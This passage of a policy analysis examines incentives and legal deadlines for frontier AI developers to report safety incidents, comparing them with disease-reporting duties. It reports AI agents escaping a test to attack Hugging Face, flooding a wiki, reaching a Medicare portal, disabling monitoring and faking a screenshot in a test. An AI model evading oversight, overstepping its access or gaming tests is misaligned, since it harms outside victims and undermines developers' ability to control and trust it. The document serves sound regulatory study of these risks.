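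In the invented example, a company that reports the incident would pay a fine of 0.3 × 50 = 15, and a company caught hiding it would pay the full 50. R is then 115 and H is 170, so the concealment penalty has to exceed 213, the same threshold as with no incident fine. The legislature can therefore keep the fine without discouraging reports.

The result comes from a basic model with strong assumptions: people know what they have done, care only about the average fine, and face an examiner who makes no mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell relax the last two, and self-reporting keeps its advantage. But they consider only the fine and some paperwork, and a frontier developer probably fears other consequences of reporting more. A discounted fine removes one obstacle to reporting but leaves the original 100 in place.

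A legislature also has to know q to set the discount. Kaplow and Shavell point out that people who know their own detection is unlikely don't report. A company that puts its chance of exposure at 5% expects to pay 2.5 if it hides the incident, so it would lose money by reporting and paying a certain 15. A legislature can also discount its own fines much more easily than the damages owed to a victim, who may have done nothing wrong and still has to pay for the break-in.

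Kaplow and Shavell also consider cases in which the authority already knows about the harm and is looking for the culprit. They conclude that a confession should earn a large reduction in penalty when investigators have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot. By that reasoning, OpenAI would have earned only a modest reduction for contacting Hugging Face on 20 July, because Hugging Face had already come across the name of an OpenAI server. A sliding reduction rewards speed, but it is hard on a company that takes a long time to understand what happened and then reports immediately.

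Livestock economists have studied the same conflict between prevention and reporting, with compensation in place of leniency. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008) model it in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection*. In their model, only the farmer knows how much effort goes into keeping disease out before an outbreak and, afterwards, that the herd is infected. A farmer who reports loses the animals and receives an indemnity. One who stays silent is caught with a fixed probability and then receives the indemnity minus a fine. A farmer who is not caught culls the sick animals privately and sells them for what they will fetch.

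If the indemnity covered every loss, a farmer would be better off with infected animals than healthy ones, because a farmer with healthy animals has paid for precautions, while one with infected animals recovers every loss without having paid for them. Gramig and colleagues therefore use separate instruments to encourage prevention and reporting. The indemnity leaves the farmer with part of the loss, which encourages prevention, and a fine for not reporting encourages disclosure. They criticise United States policy for relying only on an indemnity based on what the animals would be worth if healthy. They warn that without a penalty for not reporting, payments that rise with the number of infected animals could even give farmers a reason to let disease in.

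The government in this model has to set one fine for all farmers, so it sets the fine high enough to persuade the farmer with the least reason to report. A single concealment penalty for AI developers would likewise have to be high enough to deter the company with the most to lose from reporting and the best chance of avoiding detection, so it would be higher than necessary for the others.

Gramig and colleagues also use the size of the outbreak as evidence of how careful the farmer was. If much of the herd is sick, the farmer probably took few precautions, and the payment per animal falls. In *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) similarly conclude that sanctioning countries in proportion to the size of the outbreak at the time of the report could reward governments that look for disease and report it early. For an AI incident, the equivalent might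 be how many systems the agents had reached, or how many days they had been active, when the company reported. But Gramig and colleagues concede that a disease as contagious as foot-and-mouth may spread through a well-run farm, and they would exempt such diseases from the reduction. Agents that copy one another's methods might spread as quickly through a careful developer's systems.

American environmental law offers some evidence on leniency. Several states protect companies that look for their own violations and report them. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. They found that keeping a company's internal audits confidential and giving it limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution. Sweeping immunity tended to increase it, which they attribute to companies making less effort at prevention. The comparison isn't conclusive, because states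 that chose sweeping immunity may have differed in other ways. Still, the results fit both models and count against forgiving an incident completely in return for a report.

Near misses are the exception, because forgiving them completely gives up very little deterrence. The discounted fine is the full fine multiplied by q, so it is close to zero for an event that outsiders would almost never discover. There is also less to deter, since a near miss did no harm.

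### What others already suspect

Trading partners can badly hurt a country that reports an outbreak, although WHO can't fine it. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned Peruvian food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007).

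Malani and Laxminarayan model this as a game between a country, its trading partners and WHO. The country decides how much to spend on looking for disease and, if it finds an outbreak, whether to report it. If it reports, WHO sends medical help, which is a form of B in the formula, and the trading partners impose sanctions. WHO and the partners can't coordinate, so the partners choose sanctions to protect themselves, ignoring the cost to the country. Only the country knows how likely an outbreak was and what its tests showed, though it can prove a positive result. It reports if the help saves it more than the sanctions cost.

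The model can also include sanctions on a country that has reported nothing. Partners have reason to impose them, because silence may mean that the country missed an outbreak or hid one. Malani and Laxminarayan give the example of Bulgaria, where poultry sales fell 60% during the bird flu scare of the mid-2000s, before anyone had found the virus there. Such sanctions encourage reporting, because a country that is already losing trade through suspicion has less to lose by reporting an outbreak.

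The same could be true of AI developers. Suppose suspicion costs a silent company 30 whatever happens later, while a company that reports avoids that loss. Reporting then costs only 70 more than silence, and the concealment penalty has to exceed 113 instead of 213 for reporting to pay. This may be why Anthropic and Meta disclosed when they did, since an admission costs less once customers suspect every developer. The effect disappears if customers assume a company with no reports is safe, as most people would.

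According to Malani and Laxminarayan, WHO could use this suspicion by offering audits that reveal how likely a country is to have an outbreak. The safest countries would accept to escape the general suspicion. The remaining countries would then look riskier, so the safest among them would want audits too, and the process could continue until only the riskiest country had refused. This approach works only if outsiders trust the auditor and respond to the results.

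Another of their results is that better tests may lead to less reporting. A more reliable test makes a positive report more convincing, so trading partners respond more harshly, and it also makes silence more reassuring. This seems to contradict the formula, in which better detection always favors reporting. But a higher q means that outsiders are more likely to find what a company has hidden, which raises the expected loss from staying silent. Better tests instead improve the reporter's own evidence, which can increase the loss that follows a report.

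AI developers have unusually good evidence about their own incidents. In the cryptocurrency case, a report that includes the model's reasoning about permission is far more damaging than one that says only that a payment went wrong. Detailed logs are essential for understanding an incident, so developers should still keep them. But a rule that requires companies to hand over the logs raises R, and another measure is needed to offset the increase.

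*Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011), the published version of the model, concludes that informal surveillance, such as following rumors of disease, is less likely to discourage disclosure than better testing is. The volunteers who searched the web in September for traces of rogue agents were doing much the same kind of surveillance.

### Putting numbers on a frontier developer

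The economic models work best when somebody can put a price on the losses. A cow has a market value, but a frontier developer's legal, reputational and competitive losses don't. OpenAI's experience doesn't provide an estimate either, because California sued after Hugging Face had revealed the attack and outsiders had exposed the German wiki, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from OpenAI's own disclosures.

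Mistakes about R matter more when detection is unlikely, because the formula divides R by q. If reporting costs 130 and the legislature believes it costs 100, the penalty is 100 too low when q is 0.3 and 50 too low when q is 0.6. Better detection therefore reduces the effect of bad estimates as well as the penalty needed. Since so little is known about R, this is a strong reason to work on detection first.

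q is just as hard to measure, because undetected incidents are missing from every list. It must also vary a great deal between incidents. Hugging Face noticed the intruder itself, while the German wiki depended on one moderator and some curious researchers. And a company bases its decision on its own guess of q, which may be far from the truth. A company that watched volunteers find one affected website after another would presumably raise its guess, even if the real chance of discovery had not changed.

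The calculation also depends on competitors, because some producers gain from a real outbreak. Gramig and colleagues model a single farmer and leave the market out. African swine fever killed or led to the culling of nearly six million pigs in Vietnam in 2019, more than a fifth of the national herd. Nguyen-Thi, Pham-Thi-Ngoc and colleagues (2021) simulated the effects in *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever* and found that the modern part of the industry, which was better protected against disease, increased its supply and income. This result follows partly from their assumptions that the disease hit only the less modern farms and that demand for modern pork rose by 10%. But traders and slaughterhouses they interviewed near one of the first outbreaks had shifted much of their business to large farms.

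A frontier developer that has to pause while it investigates is in the same position as the farms that lost their pigs. Suppose 40 of the 100 it loses by reporting comes from rivals getting ahead during the pause. If the rivals paused too, R would fall to 60 and the necessary penalty from 213 to 80, the same improvement as the safe harbor in the table. But a joint pause would also burden companies that had no incident, and they would have good reason to object. It would be less burdensome to separate the duty to report from the duty to pause, so that reporting an incident doesn't automatically stop the company's work and a regulator orders a pause only when the danger warrants it. A developer that expects such an order will still count it as part of R.

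Pauses also affect rivals' willingness to help. A company that notices another developer's agents in its network loses nothing by reporting it, and may gain. Competition therefore raises both q and R, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### Companies that don't look

The formula starts with a company that knows about an incident. A company can avoid the whole decision by not looking, and a concealment penalty makes this more tempting. Nobody can conceal something they don't know about, so an ignorant company risks H but not S. The same invented numbers, with q at 0.3 and H at 120, give the following average costs for one incident, before counting the cost of monitoring:

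| Choice | No penalty, R = 100 | S = 214, R = 100 | S = 81, R = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Look, find it and hide it | 36 | 100.2 | 60.3 |
| Look, find it and report it | 100 | 100 | 60 |

In the middle column, the penalty leads a company that has found an incident to report it, but the company would have been 64 better off not finding it. With no penalty, finding an incident doesn't leave the company worse off, because it can keep the incident to itself. A legislature that only sets a high concealment penalty may therefore get fewer reports than it hoped for and less monitoring than it had before. The safe harbor in the last column reduces the advantage of not finding an incident to 24.

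So the decision to look needs a condition of its own. Let K be the cost of monitoring and V the value to the company of finding the problem itself. If the concealment penalty is high enough to make the company report whatever it finds, looking pays when:

K − V + R − B < qH

The concealment penalty no longer appears in the calculation, so raising it further can't make a company monitor. If K is 10, the company will monitor only if V exceeds 74, or 34 with the safe harbor.

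Malani and Laxminarayan found the same link for countries. In their model, a country that would not report an outbreak spends nothing on looking for one, because knowing about it brings no benefit. They assume the country cannot control the disease on its own. As they acknowledge, a country that could treat its own patients would look for outbreaks even if it meant to keep them secret.

Frontier developers can usually fix what they find, so V may be large. An engineer who finds a model cheating in training can correct the training. If Bengio is right about undetected cheating, a company that doesn't look for it ends up with a worse model. This is probably why developers monitor as much as they do without any law requiring it. They have less reason to search old logs for harm to outsiders, because most of the benefit goes to the outsiders.

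In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) study this problem in companies that could test for their own pollution violations but feared that regulators would use the results against them. They separate looking for violations from correcting them, and find the usual remedies inadequate. They propose basing the fine on how hard the company looked, so that a company that investigated properly and still had a violation would pay less than one that made no effort.

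For an AI developer, this means adding a penalty N for inadequate monitoring, separate from the concealment penalty. If the company pays N only when an incident comes to light, monitoring pays when K − V + R − B < q(H + N). With K at 10 and V at zero, N must exceed 247. But a regulator can inspect for missing monitoring at any time, without waiting for an incident or relying on traces that a hidden break-in may not leave. If an inspection is certain, N only has to exceed 74. These figures favor the rule because they assume one incident per inspection and monitoring that never misses an incident, but checking in advance would still have an advantage under less generous assumptions.

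Other ways of raising detection do less for this problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, lists whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations among the key instruments for making AI companies more transparent. Protecting whistleblowers raises q for a dishonest company, whose staff know about the incident, but q is lower for an ignorant company because nobody there has looked and so nobody can blow the whistle. Outside evaluators are more useful because they can look for themselves.

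OpenAI's record before July doesn't prove that it chose not to know, since reading every log is expensive. Under a rule based on effort, an inspector wouldn't need to settle the motive. The inspector could ask what share of its traffic a company monitors, and OpenAI's present answer, all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, would be a reasonable standard. The quality of monitoring is harder to inspect. In the hospital case, the grading model read the work and still didn't consistently flag the problem.

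## Writing the trigger and the deadline for AI developers

When monitoring detects an incident, the developer needs to know whether it must report the incident, to whom and how soon. Three American states have passed laws on this. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has its own reporting requirement, and members of Congress have proposed several more.

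### One definition in three states

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena point out that both define it exactly as California does. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
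- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

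The first three apply only after harm. If thieves copied the weights of a very dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first until it led to an injury. The third would exclude most or all of the "over 80" losses of control that California says OpenAI admitted to, since nobody has reported any injuries from them. Only the fourth can cover a near miss, and it has several conditions that a developer could dispute.

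California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours, counted from reasonable belief. The National Law Review advises companies not to assume they can wait for final confirmation, and to record when they learned the relevant facts. Those records would help a regulator work out when the 72 hours began.

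All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. The duty to warn of an imminent death therefore begins only after an earlier injury or disaster, unless the model has deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

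Developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. In the 24-hour cases, they must tell an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police. None of the three reporting sections requires them to tell the organisation whose systems their model entered. By contrast, a country that finds a dangerous plant pest must tell its neighbours and trading partners.

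The reports can be very short. A developer gives the date, a plain description and the reasons the event qualifies. The official forms also include a question about whether the model was in internal use. The developer may send an amended report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. An animal-health authority, by contrast, has to send weekly updates until an outbreak is over or stable.

Members of the public can report too, so Hugging Face could tell California about an attack on its own network. The state must review developers' reports but may ignore the others. These sections require only the developer to report, so outside evaluators and cloud providers, unlike the vet and the laboratory, don't have to.

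### The European Union's deadlines

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers more developers. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, which excludes near misses. The results that count are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

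Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It requires a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the company can't wait for proof. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

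The code's cybersecurity category includes cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company. The American states' definition is narrower, since it would also require either an injury or proof of deception and increased catastrophic risk.

However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened in training or tests. A developer could argue that an escape from a closed test falls under the exemption. The AI Office could reply that the test was no longer closed once the model had broken into someone else's network. The outcome of this dispute could decide whether the European duty applies to the most common kind of incident so far.

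### Proposals in Congress

No general federal rule requires developers to report dangerous behaviour they find in their own models. As CNA explained in September, other laws cover some of the consequences. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. These rules may not cover a model that misbehaves in testing. The proposed SAFE exchange, a system for sharing AI incident reports, would also use a limit of four business days.

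Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill with a more direct rule on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would designate the covered models, and their developers would have seven days from discovering dangerous activity to send the department a first report, with more information to follow. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists what would count, including attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights, and signs that a model can speed up AI development on its own. None of these requires an injury. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours.

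The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would give developers 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in the sponsors' earlier draft. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

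The Senate bill S. 5601 would instead use the Pentagon's purchasing power. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* reports that the bill covers companies that have or seek at least $100 million in defense AI contracts, if they or the developers of their models spend heavily on AI research. These companies would have to report "known or suspected" material incidents, such as theft or sabotage of their models, and do so within 72 hours if there is an acute national security risk. By including suspected incidents, the bill comes closer than the others to the farmer's duty. But the incidents it lists are mainly threats to the model, which are a different kind of problem from an agent that strays into a stranger's wiki.

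| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Only some cases of deception |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Determination or reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Only some cases of deception |
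| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Only some cases of deception |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office | Mostly excluded |
| Moran's bill | Developers of designated models | Discovery of dangerous activity | Seven days | Secretary of Commerce | Included |
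| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident, more widely defined | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Included under three of four triggers |
| S. 5601 | Large Pentagon AI suppliers | Acute national security risk | 72 hours | Defense Department | Included if the risk is acute |

OpenAI published its own disclosure framework on 16 September, eleven days after it acknowledged the German wiki. A company knows its own systems and can write more precise triggers than a legislature can, but it can also rewrite them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI published the cryptocurrency case too late to meet a seven-day rule, although a public account takes longer to prepare than a private notice.

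### Whether federal law will replace the states' rules

Congress has not passed any of these bills. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that there was still no comprehensive federal law.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts the history of attempts to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration also opposed a Utah bill with a 15-day reporting requirement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died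 in the state senate, but its sponsor plans to bring it back.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft that would override state AI laws. But on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she also wants to expand incident reporting and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her party won both houses of Congress in November, but the White House remains Republican, so *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

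For incident reporting alone, a federal override might be an improvement. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced three narrow duties with a national one that covered more events. But Congress might instead choose a narrow trigger and forbid the states to widen it. California's law already has a smaller version of this problem. State officials must review every year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are out of date, but they don't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

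A developer with an incident that counts in all three states will soon have to notify four state offices. An equivalent federal rule could also reduce this duplication without an override, because each of the three laws lets the state accept compliance with such a rule instead. New York would still require a copy of the report, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

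### Three incidents under these rules

The Hugging Face incident is the hardest of the three to classify. Nobody was injured, so only the deception category of the state laws could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine whether the incident meets that category's conditions. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. This could count as deceiving the developer, or the agents may simply have used every means available. The test was designed to measure hacking skill on a set task, apparently not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy because the attack did limited damage.

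The result is odd because the attack matches much of the state laws' description of a catastrophic risk, which includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. Only the scale of the harm fell short.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report on the attack. The internal agents that OpenAI reported in October, which could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, are a better candidate for the deception category because their conduct is close to the law's wording about subverting "controls or monitoring". OpenAI could still dispute that the agents were being deceptive or that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

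If the Hugging Face attack did qualify, California's 15 days would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI recognized it, to 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, two weeks before that deadline. The 72 hours allowed by New York and Illinois would have ended on 23 July, had their rules applied. The European code's five days for a serious breach would have ended on 25 July if the exemption for testing didn't apply.

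The German wiki incident falls outside the state laws on almost any reading. Filling a nearly abandoned website with posts injures nobody, and it would be hard to argue that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. It probably isn't a serious incident under the European definition either. Moran's bill might cover it if the agents were using the wiki to escape human oversight, but they may have been using it only to exchange messages. If OpenAI staff understood on 21 June what they were looking at, the bill's seven-day deadline would have fallen on 28 June; the public found out on 4 September.

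The Medicare case is more serious because the agents reportedly opened non-public files. It still doesn't meet the state laws' definition, unless it involved an injury or deception that nobody has mentioned. Under Moran's bill, it might count as evidence of a dangerous hacking capability. OpenAI hasn't said when it discovered the case, so the deadline can't be calculated. Australia received notice on 10 September, which would have met a seven-day limit only if OpenAI discovered the case on or after 3 September, or a 15-day limit only if it did so on or after 26 August.

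| Rule | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Arguably not reportable; otherwise by 4 August | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| New York and Illinois, had they been in force | Arguably not reportable; otherwise by 23 July | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| EU code | By 25 July, if the testing exemption doesn't apply | Probably not reportable | Doubtful |
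| Moran's bill | Probably reportable, by 27 July | Arguable, by 28 June if staff understood it on 21 June | Arguable, within seven days of discovery |

Even where a duty applied, Australia would not have learned from a report to an American state that agents had been in its Medicare portal. In such a case, a separate duty to notify the affected organisation would help more than a shorter deadline for telling the regulator.

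### Why a short deadline isn't enough

New York and Illinois give developers a fifth of the time that California does to report an incident, but this would have made very little difference for the incidents of 2026, because a shorter deadline doesn't affect events that nobody has to report. Arnold and Llerena add that the government will know anyway if an incident has killed people or done $1 billion in damage.

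The Hugging Face case shows how much more depends on the trigger. The clock could have started with either of the two alerts before the attack of 11–13 July, or with OpenAI's recognition of it on 20 July. The last day for reporting would then have been:

| Clock starts | 72 hours | Four business days | Seven days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 4 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | 8 July | 9 July | 12 July | 20 July |
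| 20 July | 23 July | 24 July | 27 July | 4 August |

Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings the report forward by 12 days, while moving the trigger from 20 July to 27 June brings it forward by 23. If the trigger stays at 20 July, even a deadline of zero hours does not produce a report before the attack.

The deadline matters once the trigger is early enough. With a trigger on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline puts the report three days before the attack, and a seven-day deadline puts it in the middle of the attack. Even the earlier report might not have prevented the attack, because an official would have had to read it within a day or two, understand it and persuade OpenAI to stop a test that its own staff had just allowed to resume.

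New York's "reasonable belief" standard doesn't solve the problem. A developer can report before confirming everything, but it must reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has already occurred. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff might reasonably have believed that something was badly wrong, but they had no reason to believe that anyone was injured, and they would have needed a lawyer to tell them whether the agents' conduct met the deception test.

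### A duty to report suspicion

A rule for AI developers on the model of the farmer's duty might require a first report within 72 hours after anyone working for the company has reason to suspect that one of its models has done any of the following, whether or not it caused harm:

- entered someone else's system without permission
- disabled or got around the company's monitoring
- copied its own weights out of the company.

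These would be like smallpox in the International Health Regulations, where a single case is always notifiable.

The words "anyone working for the company" matter because OpenAI's leaders didn't know in early July about the message board that other staff had found. If the reporting period started only when leaders understood the event, poor internal communication would give a company more time to report.

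Automated alerts need a separate rule. A developer that monitors all its traffic may get thousands of alerts, most of them harmless, so treating each as a suspicion would be unreasonable. The reporting period could start when a person examines the alert, with a limit on how long an alert may go unexamined. Without that limit, a company could delay reporting by leaving alerts unread.

Other events need some judgement, and the four-question test for human disease can be adapted to them. The developer would report if at least two answers were "yes":

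1. Could the event have caused serious harm, or could it do so if it happened again?
2. Was the model's behaviour unusual or unexpected?
3. Did the model reach systems or people outside the company, or could it soon have done so?
4. Does anyone outside the company need to act, for instance by replacing a password, fixing a flaw or checking their own models?

The fourth question asks whether someone else needs to act, while the original asks about the risk of travel or trade restrictions. The nearest equivalent to the original would be to ask whether a regulator might order a pause, but that would make the company write down the case against itself. The company can more easily give an honest answer about whether someone else needs to act, and that answer identifies whom to call.

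The table applies the questions to what OpenAI's staff apparently knew at the time. The last row is a case Arnold and Llerena take from METR, in which a model told to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead.

| What staff knew | Serious harm possible | Unexpected | Outside the company | Others need to act | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents share a message board and reach the internet against the rules | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
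| 27 June: agents in a hacking test use a server as a message board | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5 July: agents control the server | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, JFrog has a flaw to fix | Yes |
| 21 June: agents fill the German wiki, if staff understood this | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes, a moderator is cleaning up | Yes |
| Medicare, once discovered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model fakes a screenshot in a test | No | No | No | No | No |

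Some of these answers are debatable, and hindsight makes them easier to give. If they are right, the first report would have been due on 29 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The wiki incident would have been reportable even if OpenAI had already described this kind of behaviour, as it says, because the agents had reached an outside website and someone there had to deal with them.

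The questions treat each event separately, so a series of small warnings can pass without a report. The message board of 27 June gets only one clear "yes", although another team had seen something similar a month earlier. A developer could keep a single log of near misses and count any repetition as a "yes" to the first question. The responders of 27 June would then have had to check the log, and might have found the entry from May.

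Near misses that don't meet the test could go to the regulator in batches. All three states already require large developers to send summaries of certain risk assessments, by default every three months, and a list of near misses could go with them. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports like these, partly because such reports take less time, and would let companies submit some reports anonymously. They also warn against a duty that begins only when a company carries out a risk assessment, since companies could then avoid reporting by doing fewer or less thorough assessments.

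### Too many reports, blame and security flaws

A wide trigger will produce false alarms. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so a duty to report every broken rule would overwhelm the regulator with trivial cases. A company that fears a penalty for not reporting also has reason to report anything doubtful and leave the regulator to assess it.

The number of events like those in the table looks manageable. If OpenAI's roughly 80 losses of control all happened within six months, there were about three a week. WOAH handles about five times as many immediate notifications of animal disease. But WOAH has had decades of practice, while a state emergency office may have nobody who can tell a worrying report from a routine one. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports that stay in an agency with little authority impose most of the burden of reporting without most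 of the benefit.

They suggest making the trigger broader when the report takes less work. The law can require a report for many kinds of event if it takes only an hour to write, but can demand a detailed investigation for only a few. They would also let an agency adjust the triggers by regulation, since behaviour that is surprising one year may be familiar the next. In the screenshot case, for example, the first model to fake its work that way may well have been worth a report.

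Another objection is that early reports assign blame before anyone knows the facts. On the first day a company may name the wrong model, or describe a contractor's mistake as an escape. The state laws make this worse by requiring developers to explain why an event counts as a critical safety incident. To report under the deception category, a developer has to state in writing that its model deceived it and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and few lawyers would let a client sign that within 72 hours.

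A first report doesn't need any such statement. It could give the time of the event, what staff saw, which outside systems the model may have reached, whether the activity has stopped, and whom the company has told. Hugging Face published a useful notice without knowing which model had attacked it. The company can explain the causes in a second report, which could also answer some of the questions that Arnold and Llerena raise: how strong the barriers were, what instructions the agents had, whether similar things had happened before, and what safeguards will be in place when testing resumes.

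Early reports could also help attackers. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test used a flaw that JFrog, the software's maker, didn't know about, and anyone who read a full description before the flaw was fixed could have used it too. Sending the details to several government offices increases the chance of a leak. The developer can therefore leave the technical details out of the first report and state only that a flaw exists and that the maker knows. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw within a day, so notifying the maker first doesn't have to delay the report to the regulator.

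The three states exempt these reports from their public records laws, which partly addresses worries about blame and security. However, confidentiality also prevents other developers from learning from the reports. A regulator could tell them about the type of failure without naming the company.

Arnold and Llerena think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, could have more relaxed deadlines so that engineers can concentrate on fixing the problem. That is reasonable for the full account, but less convincing for the first notice, and least convincing for the notice to the victim, because anyone who obtained Hugging Face's working credentials could have used them until the company replaced them. Under a sensible timetable, the developer would warn the affected organisation as soon as it identifies it, send the regulator a short notice within 72 hours of the first suspicion,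 and take several weeks to prepare the full account.

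## Designing a safe harbor

A company that reports within 72 hours of its first suspicion gives a government agency a dated record of what its staff knew, written before anyone fully understood the incident. A safe harbor limits how others can use that record. The term can refer to four different protections, and a company may have one of them but not the one it needs.

| Protection | Whom it restrains | What it still allows |
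|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The agency that holds the report | Anyone who learns of the incident elsewhere can act on it |
| Bar on use as evidence | Courts and opposing lawyers | They can prove the same facts from logs and witnesses |
| Waiver or reduction of penalties | The government | Victims can sue |
| Immunity from claims | The victims | The government can impose fines |

Each protection also disadvantages different people. Confidentiality keeps information from the public, a penalty waiver weakens deterrence, and immunity leaves the victim to bear the loss.

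### Confidential reports

North Carolina requires doctors to report a patient with tuberculosis to the local health department, which needs the patient's name to find other people who may be infected. State law makes every record that identifies the patient strictly confidential. Health workers tell the patient's contacts that they may have caught the disease, without saying who exposed them.

An AI regulator could warn other developers about a type of failure in the same way, but hiding the company's name would be harder because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of tuberculosis patients. If a regulator described agents taking over a server that ran JFrog's software, most people in the industry would guess whose agents they were.

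The three state AI laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, which keeps the reports from journalists and competitors but not from other officials. California's Office of Emergency Services can share a report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary without company names. The exemption doesn't stop the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, from using a report against the company that sent it. The EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but the AI Office both receives the reports and supervises the companies that send them.

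Confidentiality is also worth little once someone else has revealed the incident. It would not have helped OpenAI much in July, because Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

### Keeping the report out of court

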